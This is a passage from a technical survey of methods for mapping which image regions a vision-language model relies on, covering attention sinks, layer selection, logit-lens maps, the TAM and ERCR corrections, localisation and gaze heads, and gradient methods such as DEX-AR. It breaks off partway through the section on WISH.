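The Gemma-4 models are an exception. Most of their layers attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens, so the question tokens often can't attend to the text sink, and image tokens act as sinks instead. These image tokens have value vectors of normal size, and removing them changed the output noticeably without cleaning up the map. Deleting every bright patch that looks like a sink therefore isn't safe in every model.

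The two papers differ on whether the attention on sinks is wasted, but the raw map is misleading either way. Kang and colleagues moved 60% of that attention to other image tokens in selected heads, and accuracy rose slightly on most benchmarks. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, it rose from 62.0% to 63.5% on GQA and from 50.0% to 53.7% on VizWiz, two sets of questions about photographs. When Zhang and colleagues forced the freed attention onto the image, the relevant region received up to 2.6 times as much, but accuracy didn't improve. The papers used different models, benchmarks and ways of moving the attention, which could explain the different results.

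*Seeing but Not Believing* uses a simpler repair that needs no access to the keys. It replaces a patch's score with the average of its neighbours' scores if the patch's score is more than ten times that of each neighbour. In the 16-patch example, this lowers the sky patch's score, which is 84 times that of an ordinary patch, and leaves the dog patch's score, which is seven times that of an ordinary patch, unchanged. But the filter would also remove the strong score of a very small object, and it would miss two adjacent sinks.

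### Which layers follow the question

Averaging over layers combines some that respond to the question with others that don't. Researchers disagree about which are which.

*Seeing but Not Believing* found that the useful attention maps came from deep layers. The first layer spread attention almost evenly over the image, and layers 6 to 11 gave the image little attention, with no clear pattern. Deeper layers, such as 16 to 26, concentrated on a few patches that matched the evidence people had marked. The paper attributes this to the model processing the question before the image.

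*SAGE* (Song and Yoo, 2026) found that attention followed the prompt only in the middle layers. Song and Yoo gave a VLM three prompts about one photograph of a café. In the middle layers, attention moved to the menu board for the prompt about the price of an espresso and to the clock for the one about the time, and it spread out for the one requesting a general description. In the early and final layers, it stayed on nearly the same patches for all three. They also measured how much the 5% of image tokens with the most attention in each layer overlapped between prompts, and these sets again stayed nearly the same in the early and late layers.

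*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a third pattern, in which attention settles on visual features early and spreads out in later layers.

Part of the disagreement is about names, because the layers one paper calls deep may largely be the ones another calls middle. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers, so layers 16 to 26 run from about half to four-fifths of its depth.

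The papers also measure different things, so the same layer can look well grounded by one measure and unresponsive by another. *Seeing but Not Believing* scores a layer by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen evidence patch gets more attention than a randomly chosen non-evidence patch. In the 16-patch example, the dog patch beats 14 of the 15 others, so the AUROC is 0.93. But the sink gets the most attention, and if it does so for every prompt, the layer would be completely fixed by Song and Yoo's measure.

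A middle layer seems the safest first guess for a practical map. Zhang and colleagues took their map from two layers near half depth, where attention responded most to the question. But *AnswerMap* found that the best layer changes from model to model, so it is better to choose the layer using labelled examples. *Seeing but Not Believing* needed about 100 questions with marked evidence to choose the best 10% of layers. *VisionQ* (2026) repeated that procedure on three VLMs and confirmed on 800 other questions that attention in the chosen layers located the evidence. However, the procedure selects layers whose attention matches the marked evidence, which may not be what the model used to answer.

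### How much of the map depends on the words

Even maps from selected layers may contain a large part that doesn't depend on the question. *VisionQ* measured how much the maps changed when the words did. When a question was reworded without changing its meaning, the two maps overlapped by 76% to 78%. In a separate task, models judged the outputs of computer vision programs by a named criterion. When the criterion changed, the maps still overlapped by 67% to 71%. Changing the meaning altered the map only a little more than changing the wording did, though the two figures come from different images and tasks.

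Subtracting one attention map from another brings out the part that responds to the task. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) made attention maps of a scene for two tasks, searching for an object and viewing freely. It then subtracted the free-viewing map from the search map, which cancels out any patch that is equally bright in both. The paper did the same with data from people, and the correlation between the model and human differences averaged 0.530 for Qwen and 0.487 for Gemma when the object was in the picture, and 0.310 and 0.249 when it wasn't. The models' attention therefore shifts with the task roughly as people's does, though this is hard to see in a single raw map.

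Developers can also use the subtraction as a quick check. If the maps for "dog" and "lawn" share a bright spot in the sky, that spot probably has nothing to do with either word. If the subtraction leaves a blank map, the result is harder to interpret, since both words could depend on the same region.

### Information that the map misses

The position that predicts the answer can receive image information without attending directly to the image. Suppose the question is "What colour is the grass?" In an early layer, the token for "grass" attends to the lawn patches and takes in information from them. In a later layer, the predicting position attends to "grass" and receives that information. The lawn stays dark in the answer's attention map because the predicting position got the information through a text token. *VisionQ* cites earlier work that found question tokens collect image information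 in this way.

*VisionQ* also used attention knockout to block the direct route from the image to the answer in its three models. On multiple-choice questions about the outputs of computer vision programs, the probability of the answer fell by only 4.1%, 1.8% and 15.6%. The image information may have reached the answer through the question tokens, or the models may have made little use of the images for these questions. Also blocking the question tokens from attending to the image would help distinguish these explanations.

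Attention weights also can't show whether a patch counts for or against a word. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) argues that a faithful explanation should show both this and how important a feature is.

A bright patch in the attention map also may not show where the information came from, because the patch's token may already contain information from elsewhere in the image, as it does in CLIP.

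Finally, an attention map doesn't show how the feed-forward networks transform information after attention has moved it. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* used the logit lens, which runs a model's output layer on an intermediate state to see which words the model favours at that point, and measured how far the correct word's logit was ahead of its closest competitor's. At the layer where image information had the most influence, feed-forward networks supplied 48% to 82% of the growth in that lead, depending on the model.

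### Whether attention predicts a correct answer

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* tested the common belief that a sharply focused attention map means a trustworthy answer. Its procedure, the VLM Reliability Probe, compares how well attention, internal states and repeated answers predict correctness in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, which have 3 to 7 billion parameters.

For attention, the probe averages the heads in each layer and scales the patch weights to sum to 1. It then measures how spread out they are with the entropy,

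$$H_s = -\sum_{j} \tilde{m}_j \log \tilde{m}_j$$

where $\tilde{m}_j$ is the scaled weight of patch $j$. The entropy is lowest when one patch holds all the weight. The probe also counts how many separate clusters the strongest attention forms. Over 3,090 questions, the number of clusters had a correlation of 0.001 with correctness, and the entropy had one of −0.012. Neither differed significantly from zero.

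These numbers depend on how concentrated the attention is, not on where it falls. If the sink and the dog patch swapped weights in the 16-patch example, the map would mark the dog correctly, but its entropy would stay the same. The near-zero correlation is strong evidence against using sharpness as a sign of reliability, but the position of the attention could still be informative.

More complex features of attention helped somewhat. A classifier trained on 11 of them was right 52% to 55% of the time, close to chance. A larger one using all 32 layers of LLaVA reached an AUROC of 0.725, but a simple classifier on a single internal state reached 0.956. Agreement among ten sampled answers was also a much better guide than the shape of the map, with a correlation of 0.43. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* reports the same attention figures, but it isn't independent confirmation because the two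 papers share several authors and use the same 3,090 questions.

In the same work, masking the top 30% of patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that sinks don't matter, because most of the masked patches were probably ordinary ones. In LLaVA-1.5, 30% of the 576 image tokens is about 173, while an image typically had fewer than five sinks in the models that Zhang and colleagues studied. Masking that much of an image would also be expected to lower accuracy somewhat, whichever patches were chosen. *AnswerMap*'s comparison is a better guide to how much attention adds, since hiding the most attended eighth of the image changed a little over twice as many correct answers as hiding a random eighth.

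Attention can also be on the right region when the answer is wrong. *Seeing but Not Believing* gives examples in which attention in deep layers was on the evidence, but the model refused to answer, gave only part of the answer or named something that wasn't there. In one example, the model connected "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in training text. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) found similar cases where attention was on the right region but the text gave it the wrong attribute. It also found errors where the relevant region received almost no attention.

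If the evidence is available but underused, making it more prominent should help. *Seeing but Not Believing* tested this by highlighting the most attended regions in the image and giving the altered image to the model. Accuracy improved in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. This suggests that attention often falls on useful regions, but it doesn't show that the original answer was based on them.

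### The debate about attention as explanation

Researchers had already debated this for text-only models. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and different weights should lead to different predictions. The second expectation often failed. Jain and Wallace could construct weights that fell on entirely different words, for instance in a negative film review, and still get effectively the same prediction. Even shuffling the weights at random often changed the output very little.

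Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on how one defines explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. They proposed four tests, including a comparison with uniform weights and a measure of how much attention varies between training runs with different random seeds. The constructed weights did badly on one of these tests, so the existence of an alternative map didn't prove the original useless.

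Both papers are about older networks than the transformers in VLMs, but the argument also applies to VLMs. Removing the sinks drastically changes a VLM's attention map but leaves its answers almost unchanged, much as substituting the alternative weights did in 2019. But this edit mainly affects tokens with small value vectors, so it is weak evidence about the attention on other patches.

The question was still open in November 2026. Wahba and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, with attention identifying the regions that a prediction needs in some settings but not in others. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) state a similar conclusion in the title of their paper, *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous*. If faithfulness varies from one input to the next, a good average over thousands of images doesn't show that the map for a single answer is faithful,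 so each map needs its own deletion test.

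## Projecting image tokens onto the generated word

A logit-lens map is based on the content of the image tokens, not on the attention they receive. It applies the VLM's output layer to each image token. For a generated word $t$, the score of patch $j$ is

$$A_t[j] = \max(0,\; h_j \cdot w_t)$$

where $h_j$ is the final state of image token $j$ and $w_t$ is the row of output weights that produces the word's logit. Placing the scores on the grid of patches gives the map. For example, if the output weights for "dog" are (2, −1), a patch with the state (2, 0) scores 4. A patch with the state (0, 2) scores −2, which becomes 0. The method needs no gradients and no choice of attention heads.

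### Whether image tokens resemble words

VLMs are trained to make correct predictions only at text positions, so their training gives little reason to expect this projection to work. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) shows that the final states of the image tokens receive no gradient. Their states in earlier layers receive a gradient only through the attention of text tokens, so it is weak wherever the attention weights are small. The final image states also can't affect the answer, because no later layer uses them. CLIP's final image tokens have the same problem.

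However, the same layers process image and text tokens, and they gradually move each text token's state towards the output weights of likely next words. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, suggest that the same happens to image tokens. They applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5 on 170 photographs with fairly large objects. In the best layer for each photograph, the object's class was the top word for 23.7% of the object's tokens on average. The figure for Qwen2-VL-2B was 6.5%.

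This test is strict because the class name has to score higher than everything else in the vocabulary. Some tokens on a patterned sweater gave "swe" and "diam", and these don't count as correct even though they probably stand for "sweater" and "diamond". A map only requires the word to score higher on its object than elsewhere.

Neo and colleagues also found that information about an object stays close to its own patches. They replaced selected image tokens with an average token before the language model received them. Replacing the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 in total, removed the object from 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it, compared with 2% when they replaced 40 random tokens. But a high score doesn't prove that the model uses a token. Numbers that may have been object counts sometimes appeared on background tokens, and replacing those tokens didn't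 change the description.

The output weights may not be the best vectors to compare image tokens with. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) instead compared the tokens with the hidden states of words in about three million captions. A VLM then judged whether any of the five closest words fitted the image. At least one did for 68% of image tokens, averaged over 15 VLMs and their layers, compared with 24% for the logit lens. One reason for the difference is that the output layer predicts the next word, so on a patch showing the printed word "couch", the logit lens could give "potato". A dark patch in a logit-lens map therefore doesn't show that its token lacks the concept.

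A token can also score too high because its vector is long. Suppose the output weights have length 1. A dog patch with a state of length 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.5 to "dog" scores 1, while a sink with length 20 and a similarity of 0.1 scores 2. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) therefore uses the cosine similarity as the score. On RefCOCO, a test of outlining the object that a phrase describes, this raised the overlap from 63.2% to 66.2% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The new map also omits the softmax over the vocabulary, so vector length may explain only part of the gain.

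Training can directly strengthen the link. Using logit-lens supervision, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki trained the same model to give an object's name a high probability at image tokens inside the object's box and a low probability at those outside it. The overlap rose to 71.2%, compared with 65.1% after further training without this goal. The sharper maps describe only the retrained model.

Image tokens can also encode the right word when the model gives the wrong answer. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on logit-lens rankings to detect evidence of an object's colour, material or shape. They estimate that evidence for the right answer was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. If a model calls a red traffic light green, the map for "red" may still mark the light, because the map shows what the image tokens encode,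 whether or not the answer depends on it.

### How "plate" appears in the map for "fork"

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, found another fault in these maps. When Qwen2-VL-2B wrote a caption that mentioned a plate and then a fork, the map for "fork" also marked the plate. They argue that words generated earlier leave unwanted activations in the maps of later words.

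In random pairs of words, more closely related words had more similar maps. The correlation between relatedness and the distance between maps was −0.16, and it strengthened to −0.36 when each word was paired with its most related one. The effect is modest, since even the stronger correlation accounts for only about 13% of the variation.

However, the word "plate" can't have changed the image tokens. As Veikherman and colleagues point out, image tokens come before the question in most current VLMs, and the causal mask keeps them from using later text. In such a model, the raw map for "fork" is the same whether or not the caption mentions a plate. A likelier explanation is that the plate's tokens contain information about their surroundings, including the fork, or that the two words have similar output weights. For example, if the weights are (2, 1) for "plate" and (1, 2) for "fork", a plate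 patch with the state (2, 0) scores 4 for "plate" and 2 for "fork".

### The Token Activation Map

The method by Li and colleagues, the Token Activation Map (TAM), estimates the unwanted part of a map from the maps of earlier words and subtracts it. It has five steps:

1. Compute the raw map $A_t$ for the word, and a raw map $A_k$ for every earlier token $k$ in the prompt and answer.
2. Measure how relevant each earlier token is to the word by applying the word's output weights to that token's state: $r_k = \max(0, h_k \cdot w_t)$. Earlier copies of the same token get a relevance of zero, so that a repeated word doesn't erase itself.
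3. Average the earlier maps, weighted by relevance, to get the interference map $E$.
4. Find the scale $s$ at which $sE$ is closest to $A_t$ by least squares.
5. Subtract $sE$ from $A_t$, smooth the result with a filter $\mathcal{D}$ and replace negative values with zero.

In symbols, with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero,

$$E = \sum_k \frac{r_k}{\sum_m r_m + \epsilon}\, A_k, \qquad s = \arg\min_s \sum_j \left(A_t[j] - sE[j]\right)^2 = \frac{A_t \cdot E}{E \cdot E}$$

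$$\bar{A}_t = \max\left(0,\; \mathcal{D}(A_t - sE)\right)$$

Suppose a picture has four patches and the raw map for "fork" is $A = (4, 1, 3, 0)$. If "plate" is the only relevant earlier word and its map is $E = (0, 0, 3, 0)$, then $s = 9/9 = 1$. The subtraction leaves $(4, 1, 0, 0)$, which marks only the fork.

The result is worse if the fork's prongs rest on the plate, so that the first patch shows both objects. The map for "plate" might then be $(4, 0, 4, 0)$, which gives $s = 28/32 = 0.875$. The table shows both cases before filtering, with negative values set to zero.

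| Patch | Raw map for "fork" | "Plate", objects apart | Result | "Plate", objects overlapping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prongs | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Handle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Tablecloth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second case, the subtraction removes most of the real evidence for the prongs, so they end up darker than the handle. If a caption calls the same animal first "dog" and then "puppy", and the two raw maps are identical, the map for "puppy" becomes blank.

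The result also depends on word order. TAM subtracts the plate from the fork's map in "a plate and a fork", but subtracts the fork from the plate's map in "a fork and a plate", even though the raw maps are the same in both cases.

The last operation, the rank Gaussian filter, removes isolated bright spots. It takes the nine values in a 3-by-3 window, sorts them and averages them with weights that are largest at the median:

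$$g_i = \exp\left(-\frac{(i - i_{\text{med}})^2}{2(\sigma/\mu)^2}\right)$$

Here $i$ is a value's rank, $i_{\text{med}}$ is the median rank, and $\sigma$ and $\mu$ are the standard deviation and mean of the nine values. For a window with the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9, the mean is 1.9. The filter gives about 1.1 if its weights sum to 1, so the 9 has little effect. An object that covers only one patch would be filtered out in the same way.

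### Scoring object words and function words

Li and colleagues use three scores. Obj-IoU is the mean IoU between the maps of $o$ object words and hand-drawn or dataset outlines $G_i$. Otsu's method, which looks for the best split of the values into two groups, sets the cut-off for each map and gives the mask $B_i$. Func-IoU covers $u$ function words, such as "and" and "the", and assumes that their maps should be blank. It is the average share of the image that stays below a cut-off $b_i$, which comes from the nouns in the same caption. F1-IoU combines the two:

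$$\text{Obj-IoU} = \frac{1}{o}\sum_{i=1}^{o} \frac{|B_i \cap G_i|}{|B_i \cup G_i|}, \qquad \text{Func-IoU} = \frac{1}{u}\sum_{i=1}^{u} \frac{|A_i < b_i|}{|\text{image}|}$$

$$\text{F1-IoU} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Obj-IoU} \cdot \text{Func-IoU}}{\text{Obj-IoU} + \text{Func-IoU}}$$

The combined score penalises a method that leaves almost everything dark. These are the results in percent for Qwen2-VL-2B on COCO Caption and OpenPSG, another set of photographs with outlined objects:

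| Map | COCO: Obj | COCO: Func | COCO: F1 | OpenPSG: Obj | OpenPSG: Func | OpenPSG: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 8.20 | 92.87 | 15.07 | 10.58 | 94.28 | 19.03 |
| Raw logit-lens map | 21.23 | 51.93 | 30.14 | 22.93 | 48.57 | 31.15 |
| TAM | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 | 26.26 | 92.99 | 40.95 |

TAM raises F1-IoU by 9.0 points on COCO Caption and 9.8 on OpenPSG. The gain on OpenPSG comes mostly from darker maps for function words. The improvement in Func-IoU alone would have raised F1-IoU there to 36.8%.

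The method improved F1-IoU in all seven models that Li and colleagues tested, which came from the LLaVA-1.5, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL families. The gains ranged from 5.5 to 11.0 points on COCO Caption and from 5.2 to 11.2 on OpenPSG. On GranDf, the average gain was 4.9 points. But Obj-IoU stayed below 31% for every model and dataset, so the maps still outline objects poorly.

In ablations on COCO Caption, the filter alone improved object maps more than subtraction alone. Subtraction raised Obj-IoU by 1.2 points, the filter by 3.6, and both together by 6.1. Subtraction helped more with function words, raising Func-IoU by 17.1 points. The new filter was only slightly better than a standard Gaussian filter, with an F1-IoU of 39.1% compared with 38.2%.

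### Why the subtraction is not causal inference

Li and colleagues call the subtraction "estimated causal inference". They take the idea from the potential outcome model, which compares what happened with what would have happened under a different condition. TAM uses the interference map to represent the outcome under the other condition, but it computes that map from the same run of the model, without removing a word or hiding a region to see what changes.

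A real experiment would be to delete "plate" from the caption and recompute the raw map for "fork". When the image comes before the text, the causal mask guarantees that this map would stay the same. The subtraction is better described as a regression adjustment, which removes the part of one map that another map can predict.

The researchers support the causal label with a placebo test that replaced a word's map with that of a random earlier word. Obj-IoU fell to 6.2%, less than a quarter of TAM's score. The drop shows that the maps differ between words, but any method that roughly located objects would pass the same test.

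They also draw causal conclusions from individual maps. When a model misidentified land birds on artificial water backgrounds as waterbirds, the map marked the water, and they concluded that the background had caused the error. That may be right, but confirming it would require changing the background and asking the model again.

They measured plausibility instead of faithfulness for two reasons. Hiding part of the image makes a VLM generate different text, so the word under study may vanish or appear in a new context. Repeating the test for many words and regions also takes too much computation. The first problem is easy to solve by keeping the original text fixed and measuring the probability of the same word after changing the image.

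### Recombining evidence and removing predictable context

*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* uses this fixed-text test and changes TAM in two ways. Its method, ERCR, first processes the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size, which divides the objects into patches differently each time. ERCR computes a raw map for the same word at each size, then aligns and averages the maps, which favours regions that are bright in all three. Two of the three maps come from resized images that the model did not use when it wrote the answer.

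The second change is to the weights on earlier words. ERCR compares the 50 likeliest words at each earlier position with those for the target word. The rank overlap $r_k$ is high when the two lists share many of their top words. The weight of earlier token $k$ is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1 - r_k}{\sum_m (1 - r_m) + \epsilon}$$

ERCR reverses TAM's weighting by giving the least related words the most weight. The paper's reason is that a related word's map is more likely to contain real evidence for the target. If the overlap with "fork" is 0.6 for "plate" and 0.1 for "is", their weights are about 0.31 and 0.69. ERCR then fits the scale, subtracts and filters as TAM does.

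With Qwen2-VL-2B, ERCR raised F1-IoU from TAM's 39.10% to 44.45% on COCO Caption, from 40.95% to 44.64% on OpenPSG, and from 30.83% to 37.20% on GranDf. It beat TAM with all nine models tested, by 2.9 to 14.6 points. It took 1.93 seconds per image, compared with 1.61 for TAM.

The ablation on COCO Caption compares weights for the earlier words. All but the last row use a single image size, and every row includes the filter.

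| What the method subtracts | Obj-IoU | Func-IoU | F1-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.82 | 43.34 | 31.57 |
| Plain average of earlier maps | 27.84 | 49.85 | 35.72 |
| Average favouring related words (TAM) | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 |
| Average favouring unrelated words | 27.07 | 91.43 | 41.78 |
| The same, with three image sizes (ERCR) | 29.35 | 91.57 | 44.45 |

For object words, the three weightings score within a point of each other, with the plain average slightly ahead. The problem therefore seems to come less from related words such as "plate" than from a background pattern that appears in the maps of most words, much like the spots that an empty string produced in CLIP.

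Subtraction still removes real evidence. In a sample of object words, it removed 83% of the map's score outside the object's outline, but also 58% of the score inside it. The paper acknowledges that an earlier word's map may contain useful evidence when that word and the current one refer to the same region.

In the fixed-text test, the researchers removed the 30% of the image that each map ranked highest. With Qwen2-VL-2B, the log-probability of the word fell by 1.96 for the raw map, 2.18 for TAM and 2.40 for ERCR, which means the probability was divided by about 7, 9 and 11. The corrections made a much larger difference with InternVL2.5-8B, where the drops were 0.48, 2.02 and 2.27. The final image states that produce these maps can't affect the answer, but they evidently help locate pixels that do. The published comparison doesn't include a random ranking of regions, so it is hard to tell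 how much of each drop comes simply from losing 30% of the image.

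## Selecting attention heads and weighting them by gradients

In LLaVA-1.5, averaging attention over all heads produces a poor map, but a few individual heads reliably mark named objects. Several methods therefore use attention from selected heads. They use different criteria to select them, and a head that attends to the right object doesn't necessarily affect the word.

### Heads that mark the named object

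Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, searched for such heads in ten VLMs. They gave each model a photograph and a phrase describing one object in it, and took the attention weights from the last token of the phrase to the image. Their procedure uses no boxes or outlines:

1. Add up each head's weights on the image, average the sums over 1,000 examples and keep the heads above a cut-off. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the cut-off was 0.24.
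2. In each example, mark the patches with more than the map's mean weight and group neighbouring marked patches into clusters.
3. Compute the spatial entropy, which is low when the marked patches form few clusters.
4. Rank the heads by how often they are among the ten with the lowest entropy.

The spatial entropy is

$$H = -\sum_n P_n \log P_n$$

where $P_n$ is the share of the marked patches that belong to cluster $n$. A single cluster gives 0, two clusters of six and two patches give 0.56, and eight separate patches give 2.08.

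The top-ranked heads are the localisation heads. Kang and colleagues smoothed the maps of the top three, added them together, and drew a box around the brightest region. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, this box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the labelled box for 86.5% of the phrases in the RefCOCO validation set, compared with 87.0% for Shikra-7B, a VLM fine-tuned to output boxes. The heads also contain location information that is often missing from LLaVA's text output. On RefCOCOg, a related set with longer phrases, the same model was right 2.9% of the time when prompted directly for coordinates, compared with 82.3% for the three heads.

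Three heads worked better than one or five. The researchers passed the box to SAM, a segmentation model, to get outlines. Averaged over the ten VLMs, the overlap between SAM's outlines and the labelled ones was 64.5% with one head, 67.1% with three and 58.9% with five.

Neither criterion depends on whether the cluster is on the object, so a head that always attends to one sink patch could meet both. But higher-ranked heads overlapped more with the labelled objects in every model. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, box accuracy was 87.2% using both criteria, 23.9% using the attention sum alone and 31.3% using the entropy alone. Choosing three heads separately for each photograph lowered accuracy to 67.4%, because a compact spot in one picture may be unrelated to the phrase.

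These tests measure whether the object described in an input phrase can be located, not why the model produced a word. Kang and colleagues suggest that localisation heads may give only indirect support when the model generates text normally.

### Heads that steer the description

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, selected heads by whether their attention moves when the question changes. They joined six comic panels into a strip and asked Qwen3-VL-8B what was happening in each panel in turn. If $A_{k,j}$ is a head's total attention on panel $j$ when the question is about panel $k$, its gaze score is

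$$\text{GazeScore} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

A head that always puts 0.3 of its attention on the correct panel scores 0.3, while one that puts 0.6 on the first panel for every question scores only 0.1. The researchers averaged the scores over 500 strips and kept the top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads.

They then forced the image attention of these heads onto one panel and asked about the whole strip. The answer described the chosen panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Changing other heads the same way gave 14.6%, and changing every head broke the output. Changing only five gaze heads gave 36%. On COCO photographs, the researchers directed the attention to one object's box. The answer named that object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when they redirected other heads.

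Moving the attention changed what the model described, which is much better evidence of routing than a map that merely looks right. The intervention is extreme, though. It shows that the model can describe whatever region the heads are forced to read, but not that a given answer would change if its highlighted region were removed.

Localisation heads also steered the answer when Gandikota and Bau intervened on them in the same way, but less well than gaze heads. The two selections differ a lot. Only 13 heads were in the top 100 of both selections and of a third published set, chosen for unusually high attention to the image.

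The contrast is sharper in LLaVA-1.5. Its localisation heads find objects well, but redirecting the gaze heads of the 13-billion-parameter version succeeded only 39.0% of the time. The success rate for Bunny-3B was 8.3%. Gandikota and Bau suspect that redirection often fails when developers freeze the image encoder while training the VLM, but they haven't tested this in a controlled comparison. Good localisation therefore doesn't guarantee that redirecting a model's attention will reliably change its output.

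Gaze heads also handle only some stages of a description task. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identified heads for several stages and compared them with the published list of gaze heads. Of the 32 heads that read the region being described, 23 were in the top 100. Only 3 of the 18 heads that help link a query to the right item were in the top 100, about as many as expected by chance, and none of the 16 that select the output language were. A map of attention to the described region therefore leaves out the linking and language-selection stages.

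### What a gradient adds

An attention weight measures how much a head reads from a patch. The gradient measures how much the word's logit would rise if that weight increased slightly.

Within one layer, ignoring normalisation and the feed-forward network, the gradient is the dot product of the word's output weights and the vector the head would output if all its attention went to that patch. This is the "match" in the earlier CLIP example. Gradients also help with attention sinks, because a sink with a short value vector usually has a small gradient.

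Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced an influential way of combining the two in 2021, for transformers that process two modalities or have an encoder and a decoder. Their relevance propagation keeps a table $R$ of how relevant each original token is to each current one. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, restate it for VLMs as

$$R^0 = I, \qquad R^\ell = R^{\ell-1} + \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_h A^{\ell,h} \odot \frac{\partial o(y)}{\partial A^{\ell,h}}\right) R^{\ell-1}$$

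Here $I$ is the identity matrix, so each token starts out relevant only to itself, and $\odot$ multiplies the tables of weights and gradients entry by entry. In a VLM, one table covers the image and text tokens together. The map for a generated word is the final table's row for the position that predicts it, restricted to the image tokens. The map for a whole answer is the sum of its words' maps.

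Multiplying by $R^{\ell-1}$ also counts image patches that affect the prediction through other tokens. Suppose the token for "grass" attends to a lawn patch in the first layer, where the attention weight times its gradient is 0.5, and the predicting position attends to "grass" in the second layer, where this product is 0.3. The lawn patch then gets a relevance of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, even if the predicting position never attends to it directly.

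This broader coverage hasn't consistently produced better maps. On Pascal VOC photographs, Wahba and colleagues found that relevance propagation had a higher IoU than raw attention with LLaVA-1.5 (18.3% against 11.2%) but a lower one with Qwen3-VL-8B (6.6% against 14.2%).

### DEX-AR: gradients layer by layer

The gradients in relevance propagation come from the final logit. DEX-AR, the method by Bousselham and colleagues, gives each layer its own target. It applies the logit lens to the predicting position after layer $\ell$, which gives the word's layer logit $\hat{o}^\ell(y)$, and takes the gradient with respect to that layer's attention weights:

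$$G_j^{\ell,h} = \frac{\partial\, \hat{o}^\ell(y)}{\partial A_j^{\ell,h}}$$

The subscript $j$ is the token that the predicting position reads from. Each head then gets a weight, which is its largest gradient on an image token minus its largest gradient on a text token, or zero if the difference is negative. The map adds up the heads' gradients with these weights:

$$w^{\ell,h} = \max\left(0,\; \max_{j \in \text{image}} G_j^{\ell,h} - \max_{j \in \text{text}} G_j^{\ell,h}\right), \qquad E_j = \sum_{\ell,h} w^{\ell,h}\, G_j^{\ell,h}$$

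If a head has gradients of 5 and 1 on two patches and 1 on the text, its weight is 4 and it adds 20 and 4 to the map. A head with gradients of 2 and 3 on the patches and 6 on the text gets a weight of zero.

Using the maximum gradient keeps heads that respond to small objects from getting too little weight. An average over the image would favour heads that respond to large regions, since the sky may cover two hundred patches and a tennis ball only two. In an ablation with LLaVA-1.5, the logarithm of the ratio of the map's intensity inside the object to that outside it was 1.64 without head weights, 3.64 with weights based on the maximum gradient, and 1.09 with weights based on the average.

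To map a whole sentence, DEX-AR also weights the words. For each word, it compares the largest image gradient with the largest text gradient across all heads and layers, and it leaves the word out of the sentence map if the text gradient is larger. Bousselham and colleagues tested this on sentences they built from Pascal VOC labels, such as "I see a dog as well as a cat", so they knew which words were filler. Without weighting, 45.0% of the map's total score fell inside the labelled objects, compared with 63.4% with head weights and 95.0% with both head and word weights. The fixed templates make this task easier than it would be on ordinary prose, where a word such as "holding" is neither filler nor the name of an object.

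*GLIMPSE* (2025) also combines attention and gradients to explain a complete free-form answer. According to the paper, standard gradient methods pick up noise in deep networks, which may make them unfaithful.

In its own tests on Pascal VOC with LLaVA-1.5, DEX-AR reached an IoU of 36.3%, compared with 28.9% for the best older method and 19.1% for raw attention. These figures use the best threshold for each image, which can't be found without the labelled outline. Using layer logits instead of the final logit added 3.3 points. With PaliGemma, DEX-AR scored only slightly higher than the best older method, at 23.6% compared with 23.3%.

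The deletion tests removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured how poorly the model then predicted a fixed correct answer. DEX-AR had the best score on ImageNet with all four models tested. On questions about photographs, its gains were small, and with LLaVA-1.5 it tied with relevance propagation.

DEX-AR's formulas contain gradients but no attention weights. A head that barely attends to a patch can therefore still dominate the map, because attending to that patch more would affect the word.

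### WISH: estimating what a knockout would do

WISH (Wahba et al., November 2026) ranks heads by how much they contributed to the word in the actual run. Measuring this directly with attention knockout requires a separate recomputation for each head and word, so WISH uses gradients to estimate how far knockout would lower the layer logit.

When a head loses access to a set of patches $R$, its softmax hands their attention to the remaining tokens, text included. What matters is therefore how much a patch supports the word compared with the average token that the head reads. The average gradient $\bar{G}$ and the estimated fall $\Delta$ are

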